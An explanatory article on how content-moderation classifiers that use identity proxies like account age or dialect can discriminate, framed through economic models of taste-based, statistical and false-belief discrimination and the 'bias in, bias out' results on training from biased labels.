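# Statistical and Taste-Based Discrimination in AI Content Classifiers That Use Identity Proxies

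## What does it mean for a content classifier to judge the user?

A content classifier is a trained model that estimates how likely a post, edit or request is to break a rule. Discussion sites, newspapers and encyclopedias use these models to catch spam, abuse and vandalism, because more text arrives than their moderators can read. Many of the models also use facts about the writer, so two people who post the same thing can get different results. Economists have studied such unequal treatment since the 1950s, often in hiring and lending, and they explain it in two main ways. Decision-makers may use a person's group as evidence about something they can't observe, or they may simply dislike the group.

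In a hypothetical case, two members of a photography forum answer a question about tripods in the same words: "Mine snapped after a week, so I bought this one instead", with a link to a shop. One member's account is three weeks old and the other's is ten years old. The forum's filter removes only the newcomer's post. Its other inputs are the same for both posts, so the difference in account age led to the different decisions. The newcomer could be the shop's owner or a photographer whose tripod broke, and the post doesn't show which.

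### How a content classifier works

A classifier receives information about each item in the form of features. To train one, developers collect past items and give each a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the features and label together a labelled example.

Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) give one such example in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, a July 2022 edit to the English article on balaclavas. Someone without an account added the sentence "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" and described the change as "grammar". The features include the added text, the change in the article's length, the editing tool and a mark showing that the editor was anonymous. The label records that another editor reverted, or undid, the edit. In their system, language models first score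 the changes to the text. A second model then combines those scores with data about the edit and, in some versions, about the editor, and returns the probability of a revert.

Training adjusts the model so that its predictions come closer to the labels. The model therefore learns to predict what people did with past content, rather than whether that content broke a rule. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) uses reader comments, with 1,011,773 labelled "online" and 62,320 labelled "deleted". Either label can be wrong. For example, an abusive comment may be labelled "online" because nobody noticed it.

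Reverts can be unreliable labels for bad edits. In Wikipedia edit wars, where two editors keep undoing each other's work, about half of the reverted edits are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism, so Trokhymovych and colleagues filtered these sequences out of their data. Labels have label bias when they are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives arrest records as an example. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black people will offend.

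A trained classifier usually gives a score between 0 and 1, and the site usually acts when that score is above a threshold. People choose the threshold rather than getting it from training. Google's beginner lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a hypothetical spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

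One working example is Automoderator, a tool from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation says the tool scores edits and reverts any that score above a threshold, which each community can set. The threshold on the Turkish Wikipedia is about 0.985, according to Chris Albon, who describes the tool as a way to spare volunteers the most obvious vandalism. In a January 2026 test of the scoring model, the foundation got a score of about 0.85 for one edit and the prediction "true", meaning that a revert was likely. Automoderator would not revert an edit with that score under the Turkish setting.

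A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier marks as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it passes as harmless. Raising the threshold for marking violations generally reduces false positives but lets more violations through, so the right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. Error totals also don't show who is affected. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and legal experts, points out that two algorithms with identical error rates can make their mistakes on very different sets of people.

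The number of false positives also depends on the base rate, which is the share of a group's content that breaks the rule. Suppose the base rate of disguised advertisements on the photography forum is 1%, so 10,000 posts include 100 advertisements and 9,900 honest posts. A filter that catches 90 of the advertisements and wrongly removes 2% of the honest posts will take down 198 honest posts, more than twice the number of advertisements it catches.

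Now suppose that 1 in 5 posts from new accounts is an advertisement. Out of 10,000 posts from newcomers, a filter with the same error rates removes 1,800 advertisements and 160 honest posts. A removal is far more likely to be correct here, although a newcomer's honest post has the same 2% chance of being removed as anyone else's.

Moderation records do not give the base rate directly. In the newspaper collection, moderators deleted about 6% of the comments. The share that broke the rules could be higher or lower, and it could differ between groups of readers in ways the deletions do not reflect.

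### Identity proxies

An identity proxy is a cue about the user rather than the content, such as account age, registration, location or dialect. Account age is relevant to a forum because it may indicate something the forum cannot observe, such as whether the user came to sell products.

Developers give some of these cues to the model as features. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Language-agnostic revert risk*, a draft description of the model that Automoderator was using in September 2024, lists three features about the user: account age, number of earlier edits and number of user groups. The other features concern the article, such as changes in its references, images and links. The model does not process the words, so it can work in any language. An insult and a useful sentence may therefore produce similar inputs, which leaves more room for the facts about the user to affect the score. The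 description also warns that the model may be biased against new users and people who edit without an account.

Other systems combine a closer analysis of the content with data about the user. *Wikidata vandalism detection with graph linguistic fusion* describes a classifier for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, whose final model uses both a content score and how long the user has been on the site. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* uses a more personal cue, the share of a reader's earlier comments that stayed online. A reader's own record is better evidence about that reader than the average behaviour of newcomers. But the record consists of moderators' past decisions, so if they deleted a reader's comments without good reason, those deletions will affect how the reader's later comments are scored.

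Sites can also apply an identity proxy without a trained model. Some communities on Reddit, the discussion site, reject posts from accounts that are too new or have too little "karma", a running score based on other users' votes. Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Reddit described such thresholds as "invisible barriers" for new users and said that it wanted communities to rely on them less. A rule of this kind ignores the content, so accounts of the same age would get the same treatment whether they posted either of the tripod posts or a death threat.

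One of Reddit's intended replacements is Rules Hub, which uses large language models to check posts against the intent of a community's rules, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Judging the content more closely could reduce the need to consider account age, but the writer's identity could still affect the judgment because a model can infer some identity proxies from the text itself.

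Dialect and writing style are the main examples. Spelling, slang, greetings and sentence length all carry information about who is writing. A classifier can respond to dialect without having a feature for it. If moderators removed posts containing a certain expression more often than other posts, training can attach a higher score to that expression, and the people who use it most will get higher scores whatever they are saying. Something similar may be true of whether an editor is registered. Trokhymovych and colleagues concluded that anonymous editors change text in characteristic ways, so a model without registration data may still pick up some of the same signal from the edits.

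The two routes call for different kinds of inspection. A developer can see account age in the list of features, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it responds to dialect, for example by comparing its scores for harmless posts that say the same thing in different dialects. Dialect is also harder to remove than a listed feature, because the words that mark the dialect also carry the post's meaning.

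### Three explanations of the tripod case

The forum filter's inference may be accurate. Suppose that 85 of every 100 posts worded like this one are advertisements when they come from new accounts, compared with 20 of every 100 when they come from ten-year-old accounts. The filter scores the two posts at 0.85 and 0.20, and the forum removes anything above 0.8. Both scores are correct as averages, but removing this newcomer's post can still be a mistake, because 15 of every 100 such posts from new accounts are not advertisements.

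The inference could also rest on false beliefs about newcomers. Perhaps only 40 of the 100 posts from new accounts are advertisements, but the filter still scores them at 0.85. A model's scores can be wrong about a group just as a person's beliefs can, though a model has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The labels may be the cause. If moderators assumed that any newcomer who posted a link was selling something, they will have deleted honest posts, and the model will have learned from those deletions. The model will then do well when a developer tests it on more of the same moderators' decisions, because those decisions contain the same mistake.

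Or the forum may hold new users to a different standard. Suppose that 60 of every 100 such posts are advertisements, whether the account is new or old, and the filter correctly scores them all at 0.60. If the forum removes posts from new accounts above 0.5 and everyone else's above 0.8, it removes these posts only when they come from new accounts. Someone decided to remove newcomers' posts on weaker evidence, perhaps because the regulars find newcomers tiresome. That preference belongs to the people who set the thresholds or made the decisions that became labels. If it comes from the labels, the different standard can become part of the score, where it is much harder to see.

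Economists developed these ideas to explain how employers treat workers. Gary Becker proposed in 1957 that some employers have a "taste" for discrimination and will give up profit to avoid dealing with a group. Edmund Phelps argued in 1972 that an employer with no such taste may still treat groups differently, because group membership helps predict what a test or an interview leaves uncertain. Kenneth Arrow added in 1973 that an employer's beliefs about a group can become true if they discourage its members from acquiring skills by making them expect no reward.

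Taste-based discrimination, a term that comes from Becker's work, means applying a different standard to a group because of a preference about that group. Statistical discrimination, an idea from Phelps and Arrow, means using group membership as evidence about an individual when other evidence is incomplete. Discrimination based on false beliefs is harder to classify. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Becker counted an employer who was merely "ignorant of their true efficiency" as discriminating by taste, though some later economists reserved the term for intentional bias. A more recent name for the false-belief case is inaccurate statistical discrimination, which distinguishes it from both dislike and correct inferences.

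The newcomer sees the same removal notice in all three cases, but changing the outcome requires a different correction in each.

If the inference is accurate, account age supplies information that the content lacks, and the forum can try to find a better source for it. It could check whether the link earns someone a commission, or whether the same shop turns up in dozens of other posts. CCC says more generally that statistical discrimination may shrink when the decision-maker has better information about the individual. Removing account age without replacing it would leave more advertisements up. If half of these posts came from new accounts and half from old ones, every post would score about 0.53 and stay up, including the 85 in 100 newcomers' posts that are advertisements.

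If the scores reflect false beliefs, the forum needs better labels. Reviewers could rejudge a sample of old posts without seeing the accounts (blind relabelling), and the forum could then retrain the model on their answers. With a correct score of 0.40, the newcomer's post would stay up under the existing threshold.

If the forum applies a different standard, neither of these measures addresses the cause, because the scores were already right. The remedy is to use the same threshold for everyone or to defend the difference openly. If the different standard entered through the labels, changing the threshold will not be enough, and the forum still has to correct its data.

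People also disagree about whether an accurate inference needs correcting. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group traits where they help, and then treat people of similar risk alike. On that view, removing the newcomer's post can be fair even when the newcomer is honest. CCC counts the failure to treat people as individuals as an equity concern in its own right, and the honest newcomer could fairly complain of losing a post because of what other newcomers do. The site may also have a reason to care, since Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that bias against new and anonymous users can reduce the number of active editors in the long run.

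A real filter may well combine all three. New accounts on the forum could post more advertisements than old ones, the moderators' deletions could exaggerate the gap, and the forum could also set a lower threshold for newcomers. Equalising the thresholds would remove only the last part of the penalty.

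## How do the Becker, Phelps and Arrow models explain unequal treatment?

In Gary Becker's model of taste-based discrimination, dislike of a group changes the threshold for removing a post. In models of statistical discrimination, group membership changes the estimate of how likely the post is to break the rule. Some of those models start from a real difference between groups, and others explain how groups that began the same could come to differ.

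### Dislike of a group

Suppose the photography forum's moderators think that removing an honest post does four times as much harm as leaving an advertisement up. Removing a post is then worthwhile only if it is more than four times as likely to be an advertisement as to be honest, so the threshold is a 0.8 probability that the post is an advertisement.

Let c be the harm from removing an honest post and 1 − c the harm from leaving an advertisement up, so c is 0.8 here. If p is the probability that the post is an advertisement, removing it avoids an expected harm of (1 − c)p and causes an expected harm of c(1 − p). The difference is p − c, so moderators should remove the post when p is above c.

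In Becker's model, as described in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023), employers get some disutility from hiring Black workers, although Black and white workers are equally productive. A moderator could likewise get satisfaction from removing a newcomer's post, whatever it contains. If that satisfaction is worth t, removing the post is worth p − c + t to the moderator, who will remove it whenever p is above c − t. With t at 0.3, the threshold for newcomers falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

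This taste makes the forum's decisions worse. Removing 100 newcomers' posts that each have a 0.6 chance of being an advertisement takes down, on average, 60 advertisements and 40 honest posts. The moderators consider losing 40 honest posts as bad as leaving 160 advertisements up, so the removals do far more harm than good.

The taste need not be the decision-maker's own. An employer may also turn away workers whom customers or other staff dislike.

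The main theoretical objection to Becker's model is Arrow's argument that employers without a taste for discrimination would make more money and should eventually take over a competitive market. Onuchic describes a reply by Dan Black, whose 1995 model treats job search as slow and uncertain. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers have less to gain from continuing to search and will accept lower pay, so even unprejudiced employers can pay them less.

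### The group as evidence

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel. The traveller will miss some good hotel dinners, but the rule makes sense if finding out about restaurants is expensive and the hotel restaurant is worse at least half the time. An employer can use race or sex in the same way, as a substitute for information about applicants that costs too much to collect.

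Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the model in a form that makes the role of the group easy to see. An employer wants to know an applicant's true skill but has only a test score, s, which equals the true skill plus random noise. If skill and noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the applicant's skill is

g·s + (1 − g)·m

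Here m is the average skill in the applicant's group, and g is the variance of true skill divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's noise. If the test is perfect, g is 1 and the estimate doesn't depend on the group average. As the test gets noisier, g falls toward 0 and the employer's estimate for each applicant moves closer to the group average.

Suppose the variance of skill is 100 and the variance of the noise is 25, so g is 0.8. Two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The employer's estimates are 68 and 66. If the noise variance were 100, g would fall to 0.5 and the estimates would be 65 and 60. A noisier test makes the employer rely more on the group average, which widens the gap between two people with the same score.

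Noise also changes how much a score affects the estimate. If a test is noisier for one group, a good score raises the estimate less for people in that group, and a bad score lowers it less. Suppose both groups average 60, but g is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second because the test is noisier for the second. A score of 80 then gives an estimate of 76 in the first group and 70 in the second. A score of 40 gives 44 and 50.

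Phelps gave more attention to the possibility that true skill varies more among Black workers, which would make employers put more weight on those workers' scores. High-scoring Black applicants would then look better than white applicants with the same score. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, citing evidence that the SAT, a US college admissions test, predicted Black students' college grades less reliably than white students'. Black workers' pay also tended to fall further behind white workers' as schooling and experience increased, which fits a noisier signal better than a more reliable one.

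### Base rates and content evidence

A post either breaks the rule or does not, so a content classifier calculates with probabilities instead of skill levels. The base rate replaces the group average, and the content evidence, meaning what can be learned from the post itself, replaces the test score. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is in posts that break the rule than in posts that do not.

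Suppose 40% of advertisements and 2% of honest posts on the forum recommend a product and link to a shop, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Suppose also that advertisements make up 10% of posts from new accounts and 1% of posts from old ones.

Of 10,000 posts from new accounts, 1,000 are advertisements and 9,000 are honest. A recommendation and a link appear together in 400 of the advertisements and 180 of the honest posts, so a new account's post with both features has a 69% chance (400 in 580) of being an advertisement. Of 10,000 posts from old accounts, 40 advertisements and 198 honest posts have both features, so the chance is 17% (40 in 238).

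A shortcut is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds of an advertisement rise from 1:9 to 20:9 for new accounts and from 1:99 to 20:99 for old accounts.

| Likelihood ratio of the content evidence | Chance of an advertisement, new account | Chance of an advertisement, old account | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 20 | 69% | 17% | 52 |
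| 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 |

As evidence that a post is dishonest gets stronger, the gap first widens, reaching about 54 points at a ratio of 30, and then closes. Strong evidence that a post is honest also closes the gap. At a ratio of 1 to 20, the chances are about 0.6% and 0.05%. Account age therefore matters most for posts like the tripod recommendation, which look somewhat suspicious but not conclusively so. Better content evidence shrinks the penalty by leaving fewer such posts.

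The forum can apply the same threshold to everyone and still require much less evidence against newcomers. To reach 0.8, a newcomer's post needs a likelihood ratio of 36, while an older member's needs 396. The forum therefore removes a post with a ratio between those two values only if the account is new.

### Does a different estimate count as discrimination?

Aigner and Cain argued that the employer in Phelps's model does not practise economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity. They judged it between groups by comparing each group's average pay with its average productivity. A test score matters to an employer only as a sign of productivity, so different pay for the same score is not enough to meet their definition.

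If only the noise differs, the two groups earn the same on average. Scores in a group with an average skill of m also average m, so the employer's estimates average g·m + (1 − g)·m, which is m. The noisier test lowers the pay of high scorers and raises the pay of low scorers by the same total amount. Aigner and Cain said that if the group averages differ, paying everyone with the same score the same wage would discriminate against the more productive group.

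Aigner and Cain also pointed out that, at every level of skill, workers from the lower-scoring group earn less on average than equally skilled workers from the other group. For example, two workers with a true skill of 70, from the groups that average 60 and 50, will both score 70 on average over many tests. With g at 0.8, the employer will value them at 68 and 66 on average. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing", although they placed its source mainly in discrimination that happened before people entered the labour market, such as in schooling.

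An honest newcomer on the forum is in the same position as that worker. Even if the filter's scores are right on average for both new and old accounts, honest newcomers will get higher scores than honest long-standing members who write the same things. Onuchic distinguishes between individual-level and group-level discrimination. A site that checks only whether its scores match the true rate in each group is testing only for group-level discrimination.

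Phelps ends the paper by saying that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical" and no less important for policy to counter.

### When the evidence is better for one group

Aigner and Cain described two ways in which equally skilled groups could earn different amounts on average. One is that employers who dislike risk may pay less for workers whose skill is harder to predict. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much, because the pay gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10% to 30%, seemed too large and because big firms can spread the risk over many workers.

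Employers may also hire only applicants whose expected skill is above a cut-off. In an extreme example, a test measures white applicants' skill perfectly but provides no information about Black applicants' skill, and the cut-off is the overall average. Half of the white applicants get jobs, but no Black applicants do, because the employer's estimate for each of them is exactly average.

Content classifiers also use cut-offs, but a noisier signal can help or harm the group being classified, depending on where the cut-off is set. Suppose 10% of posts break the rule in each of two dialects, and a filter works perfectly on one dialect and not at all on the other. Because the filter can't tell posts in the second dialect apart, it gives them all a score of 0.10. A site that removes posts above 0.8 will leave them all up, so the dialect's speakers lose no harmless posts but are exposed to all the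 harmful ones. A children's site that blocks anything above 0.05 will block them all, although 90% are harmless.

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, say that discrimination occurs when two groups have the same mix of skills but earn different average pay because employers get different signals about them. In their example, a firm has two jobs and workers come in three equally common types. In job X, a type 1 worker produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In job Y, a type 1 worker produces nothing, a type 2 worker produces 0.5 and a type 3 worker produces 3.

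The test for group A identifies type 1 workers but cannot separate types 2 and 3. The firm puts type 1 workers in job X and the rest in job Y, so every worker is in the right job and the firm gets 1.5 per worker. The test for group B identifies type 3 workers but cannot separate types 1 and 2. The firm does best by putting both types in job X, where type 2 workers produce nothing, so it gets only 1.33 per worker. In a competitive market, those amounts are the groups' average wages.

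Neither test is better for every purpose, since a firm with other jobs could find group B's test more useful. Chambers and Echenique concluded that different information about two groups is enough for discrimination, even when the information is no better for one group than for the other. They proved that discrimination is impossible only if a group's mix of skills completely determines the signals employers see.

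Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, used the same result to reach a bleaker conclusion, that discrimination is inevitable whenever equally skilled groups give off different signals. If one group's signals are less informative, every possible firm pays that group no more than the other, and at least one pays it less. If neither group's signals are more informative, some firms favour one group and some favour the other. The theorem covers every firm that could exist, so it does not show that a particular firm discriminates. For example, a firm with a single job would pay both groups the same on average.

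In moderation, the result applies to the value of the site's decisions, not to how forum members fare. The workers in these models earn whatever value the firm gets from placing them, but a forum member simply wants the post to stay up. If two groups have the same base rate and the content evidence is less informative for one, the site's mistakes about that group will do at least as much harm on average, whatever weight the site gives to each kind of mistake. The threshold determines whether that harm falls on writers or readers, as the dialect example shows.

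Escudé and colleagues also considered firms that must pay to interview a worker before seeing the worker's signal. Some firms will interview only the group with more informative signals, although both groups are equally skilled, but no firm will interview only the other group. Reviewing posts similarly takes moderators' time, so a site might reject posts in a dialect its moderators understand poorly, even though it would have sent the same posts for review if they were in a more familiar dialect.

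### Beliefs that make themselves true

Arrow's 1973 model does not require an initial difference between groups. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, list its assumptions. Employers can see a worker's race for free, must pay to find out what the worker can do, and have a prior belief about how skills vary within each group. Workers choose whether to acquire skills, and the costs of doing so are the same across groups.

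In Arrow's model, employers pay minority workers less for the same work. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, assume equal pay for the same work but let employers discriminate when choosing who gets the better job. Coate and Loury's version of the loop has four steps.

1. Employers believe that a certain share of a group is qualified for the better job.
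2. They cannot see who is qualified, so they rely on a noisy signal such as a test or an interview. The lower their opinion of the group, the stronger the signal they require.
3. Workers know roughly what standard they will face. They train if the cost is no more than the value of the better job multiplied by the extra chance of getting it that training brings.
4. The share of workers who train turns out to match the employers' belief, so the employers have no reason to change it.

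A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two identical groups can end up with very different outcomes. A test has three results: clear pass, unclear and clear fail. Trained workers get a clear pass 25% of the time and an unclear result 75% of the time. Untrained workers get an unclear result 25% of the time and a clear fail 75% of the time. Training costs are spread evenly across workers, from nothing to the full value of the better job. Employers promote any worker they are at least 80% sure has trained.

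Suppose employers believe that 75% of group W has trained. They calculate that a member of W with an unclear result has a 90% chance of having trained, so they promote everyone except those who clearly fail. A trained worker is then certain of promotion, and an untrained one has a 25% chance. Training raises the chance of promotion by 75 percentage points, which makes it worthwhile for 75% of the group.

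Suppose the same employers believe that only 25% of group B has trained. An unclear result now means a 50% chance that the worker has trained, so they promote only workers who clearly pass. Training raises a worker's chance of promotion from zero to 25%, and only 25% of the group finds it worthwhile.

Both beliefs are correct, and the low one would return after a small change. If employers raised their estimate for group B to 50%, an unclear result would still leave them only 75% sure. They would still require a clear pass, so 25% of the group would train and the estimate would fall again. The estimate would have to rise above about 57% before employers changed the standard.

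Coate and Loury showed that the low-expectation outcome is worse for both sides, because workers get fewer good jobs and employers get fewer qualified workers. The difference between groups does not prove that one is naturally less able. One employer cannot end the low-expectation outcome alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Quotas can end the stereotype in some versions of the model but make it worse in others.

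A noisy test can also make groups that start with the same abilities differ in productivity. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which employers give less weight to scores from the group with the noisier test, so its members gain less from training. Workers invest in training in proportion to that weight, g. If g is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the second group invests 37.5% less and becomes less productive.

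On the forum, the investment might be learning the rules and backing up a recommendation with photographs. If the filter removes newcomers' posts even when they do this, fewer will bother. Honest newcomers might also leave, raising the share of advertisers among those who remain. But the loop would explain only part of the difference in base rates, because some people open accounts only to sell things and would do so under any standard.

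A forum also has more control than an employer in a large labour market, because its filter sets the standard its newcomers face. Coate and Loury noted that a single employer who understood the loop would try different promotion standards to check its beliefs about workers. A forum could do the same by relaxing the filter for newcomers and watching whether their posts improve.

### False beliefs

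In the models so far, employers have accurate beliefs about each group, even where their own expectations created the difference between groups. In inaccurate statistical discrimination, employers have mistaken beliefs about a group's average, how much its members vary, or how reliable the signals about them are. Phelps allowed that an employer's beliefs could come from experience with earlier workers or from views common in society, and either source can be wrong.

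Aigner and Cain did not think that mistakes could explain lasting discrimination. Employers who undervalued Black workers would overpay white ones by comparison, and firms with better judgement would outcompete them. They found mistakes an even less convincing explanation than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer gets some satisfaction for the lost profit. They made an exception for errors shared by every current and potential employer.

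Economists have since taken false beliefs more seriously. Onuchic describes a 2019 model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which people evaluate someone's work partly from the reports of earlier evaluators, who may have been biased. Evaluators can be wrong about the group and about what the earlier evaluators believed. A moderator who relies on a member's record of past deletions faces the same problem.

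Moderators may also have less chance than employers to discover their mistakes. An employer can see how well a new hire works. If a forum removes a newcomer's honest post, the newcomer may leave, and the moderators will never learn that they were wrong.

False beliefs can produce the same decisions as dislike. Aigner and Cain pointed out that undervaluing a worker by mistake has the same effect on wages as undervaluing the worker out of prejudice. Suppose that advertisements make up 1% of posts from both new and old accounts on the forum, but the moderators believe the figure for new accounts is 10%. They will remove a newcomer's post once the likelihood ratio reaches 36, because they think the chance that it is an advertisement is then 80%. The true chance is 27%. Moderators who knew the correct base rate but disliked newcomers would remove the same posts if their taste, t, were about 0.53.

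| Reason for the stricter treatment | True base rate, new accounts | Base rate the moderators assume | Threshold for new accounts | Likelihood ratio needed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate inference | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 36 |
| False belief | 1% | 10% | 0.80 | 36 |
| Dislike | 1% | 1% | 0.27 | 36 |

In all three cases, a post from an old account stays up until the ratio reaches 396. Rejudging the newcomers' posts that only just met the standard for removal would identify the accurate forum, because about 80% of those posts would be advertisements there, compared with 27% in the other two cases. It would not distinguish false belief from dislike, which requires some evidence of what the moderators believed.

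## Will a classifier trained on biased decisions learn to penalise the proxy?

A classifier has no likes or dislikes, so moderators who dislike newcomers can affect its scores only through the labels they give and the posts they choose to check. The effect also depends on what developers train the classifier to predict.

People often sum up the worry about biased training data as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this is true for some ways of training a model, but that the opposite is true for others.

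### Three ways to train on the same decisions

Rambachan and Roth's main example is a police officer deciding which pedestrians to search for contraband. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses c on each search, and gets extra satisfaction τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches white pedestrians when the chance of finding contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians when it is at least c − τ. The forum's moderators followed the same rule when their dislike of newcomers, t, lowered the threshold from c to c − t.

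Officers notice things that nobody records, such as how a person behaves. The developers see only the recorded facts, such as age, race, time and place, and learn whether someone carried contraband only if an officer searched that person. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the true answer is available only for cases that someone chose to examine.

Suppose that 1,000 posts from new accounts look identical to the forum's classifier. The moderators, who can also read the surrounding discussion, correctly judge that 200 of the posts have a 90% chance of being advertisements, 300 have a 60% chance and 500 have a 10% chance. That makes 410 advertisements. Another 1,000 posts from old accounts have exactly the same mix. A second reviewer checks every removed post and is always right.

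With a threshold of 0.8, the moderators remove 200 of the old accounts' posts. If t is 0.3, the threshold for newcomers is 0.5 and they remove 500 of the newcomers' posts. If t is 0.8, the threshold is 0 and they remove all 1,000. The developers could train three classifiers on these records, and each would learn to score the same posts differently.

| What the classifier predicts | Old accounts | New accounts, t = 0.3 | New accounts, t = 0.8 |
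|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by a moderator | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Confirmed removal, with every other post counted as clean | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| True status, using checked posts only | 90% | 72% | 41% |

A classifier trained to predict removals becomes harsher on newcomers as the moderators' dislike of them grows. This effect is called bias inheritance. Greater dislike lowers the moderators' threshold for removing newcomers' posts. With a lower threshold, they still remove every post they would have removed before, and possibly more, so the share of newcomers' posts they remove cannot fall.

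*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a case from outside content moderation. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on the school's past admissions decisions. The people who made those decisions had apparently been biased against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds, and the program reproduced the bias. The *British Medical Journal* said the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

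A classifier trained to predict confirmed removals also inherits the moderators' bias, for nearly the same reason. Each extra removal can add a confirmed advertisement to the records but can't take one away. Every honest post in this dataset is labelled correctly. The classifier is harsher on newcomers because the moderators left up more of the old accounts' advertisements, which the developers counted as clean.

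If the classifier predicts the true status of checked posts, then the more moderators dislike newcomers, the lower it scores newcomers' posts. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. When moderators lower their threshold for newcomers, the extra posts they remove are all less suspicious than the ones they were already removing, so the average falls. In the example, a site with a threshold of 0.8 would remove these posts from old accounts but leave up identical ones from newcomers.

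After the reversal, the scores of 72% and 90% are still far too high, since the true figure for both groups is 41%. The moderators removed the most suspicious posts, and the classifier treats those as typical of all posts with the same recorded features. At t = 0.8 the newcomers' score is correct only because the moderators removed all the newcomers' posts, so selection could not distort the data.

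Inheritance and reversal also describe how scores change as dislike grows, not which group gets the higher score. If newcomers really posted more advertisements, a classifier showing bias reversal could still be harsher on them than on old members. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether any particular score is fair.

Bias sometimes leads to fewer negative labels for a group. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of judges who release Black defendants before trial only if they are especially low-risk. The Black defendants they release are then less likely to miss court than the white defendants they release, and a model trained on released defendants will learn this. The same could happen on a forum where moderators review posts before publication. If they approve only the most obviously honest posts from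 newcomers, those posts will attract few complaints, and a model trained on complaints will score newcomers leniently.

Leniency of this kind can reduce a firm's profits. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared two ways for a firm to use a prejudiced employer's records to screen applicants from a disadvantaged group. If the employer's prejudice was below a certain level, the firm earns more by using the performance of the people hired to predict how well applicants would perform. Above that level, it earns more by predicting whom the employer would have hired, even though this passes the prejudice on. This is because a very prejudiced employer hires only outstanding applicants from the group, so a model trained on their performance will overrate the group's other applicants.

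### The New York simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police programme. The records for 2008 to 2013 cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. Rambachan and Roth used stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people, and only those that included a search, because officers had to search a person to find out whether they had contraband.

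They trained a model on half of the searches to predict contraband from all the information available, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. They used its predictions to "undo" searches in the other half, treating people below a chosen risk level as if nobody had searched them. They could create as much bias as they wanted by setting a lower cut-off for Black people than for white people. They always kept half of the searches, but the share of kept searches that involved Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

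They then trained the three kinds of model on each version of the data, leaving out the officers' stated reasons. As the bias increased, the model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the models that predicted searches or successful searches placed more there.

The simulation shows that the results hold in a real dataset of limited size and with an ordinary statistical method. It is weaker evidence about actual policing, because Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves, in a way that built in the theory's assumptions. They also assumed the contraband records were accurate, which would be wrong if officers had planted evidence on some people or ignored it on others.

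### Does moderation meet the conditions for reversal?

Bias reversal requires selective labels, an unbiased measure of the outcome, and a biased person who chooses the cases and has information the model lacks. The bias can come from dislike or a false belief, as long as it leads to a different threshold.

Selective labels are common in moderation because staff can read only a small part of what people post. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They judged a random sample of 1,000 posts themselves and found 27 unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled 6. All 6 had labels of a kind that Bluesky mostly applies automatically. Another 17 were of kinds that staff usually label by hand, such as rude or threatening posts, and none of those had a label. Moderators usually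 see such posts only if someone reports them.

Which posts moderators check may therefore depend on the tastes of users as well as staff. If regulars report newcomers more readily than they report each other, even unbiased moderators will check more posts by newcomers. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether this happens on Bluesky.

Moderators often have information that a classifier lacks. Most of the posts that Bluesky labelled rude, intolerant or threatening were replies, and the moderators may have seen the conversation. Singh and colleagues judged each post without it. They found 90.9% of the labelled posts that started a conversation unsafe, compared with 71.5% of the labelled replies.

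If moderators knew nothing that the classifier didn't, their bias would affect which posts had labels but not the scores. In the forum example, every newcomer's post would then look 41% likely to be an advertisement, including any that moderators removed. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) makes the general point that scores stay accurate when selection depends only on recorded facts.

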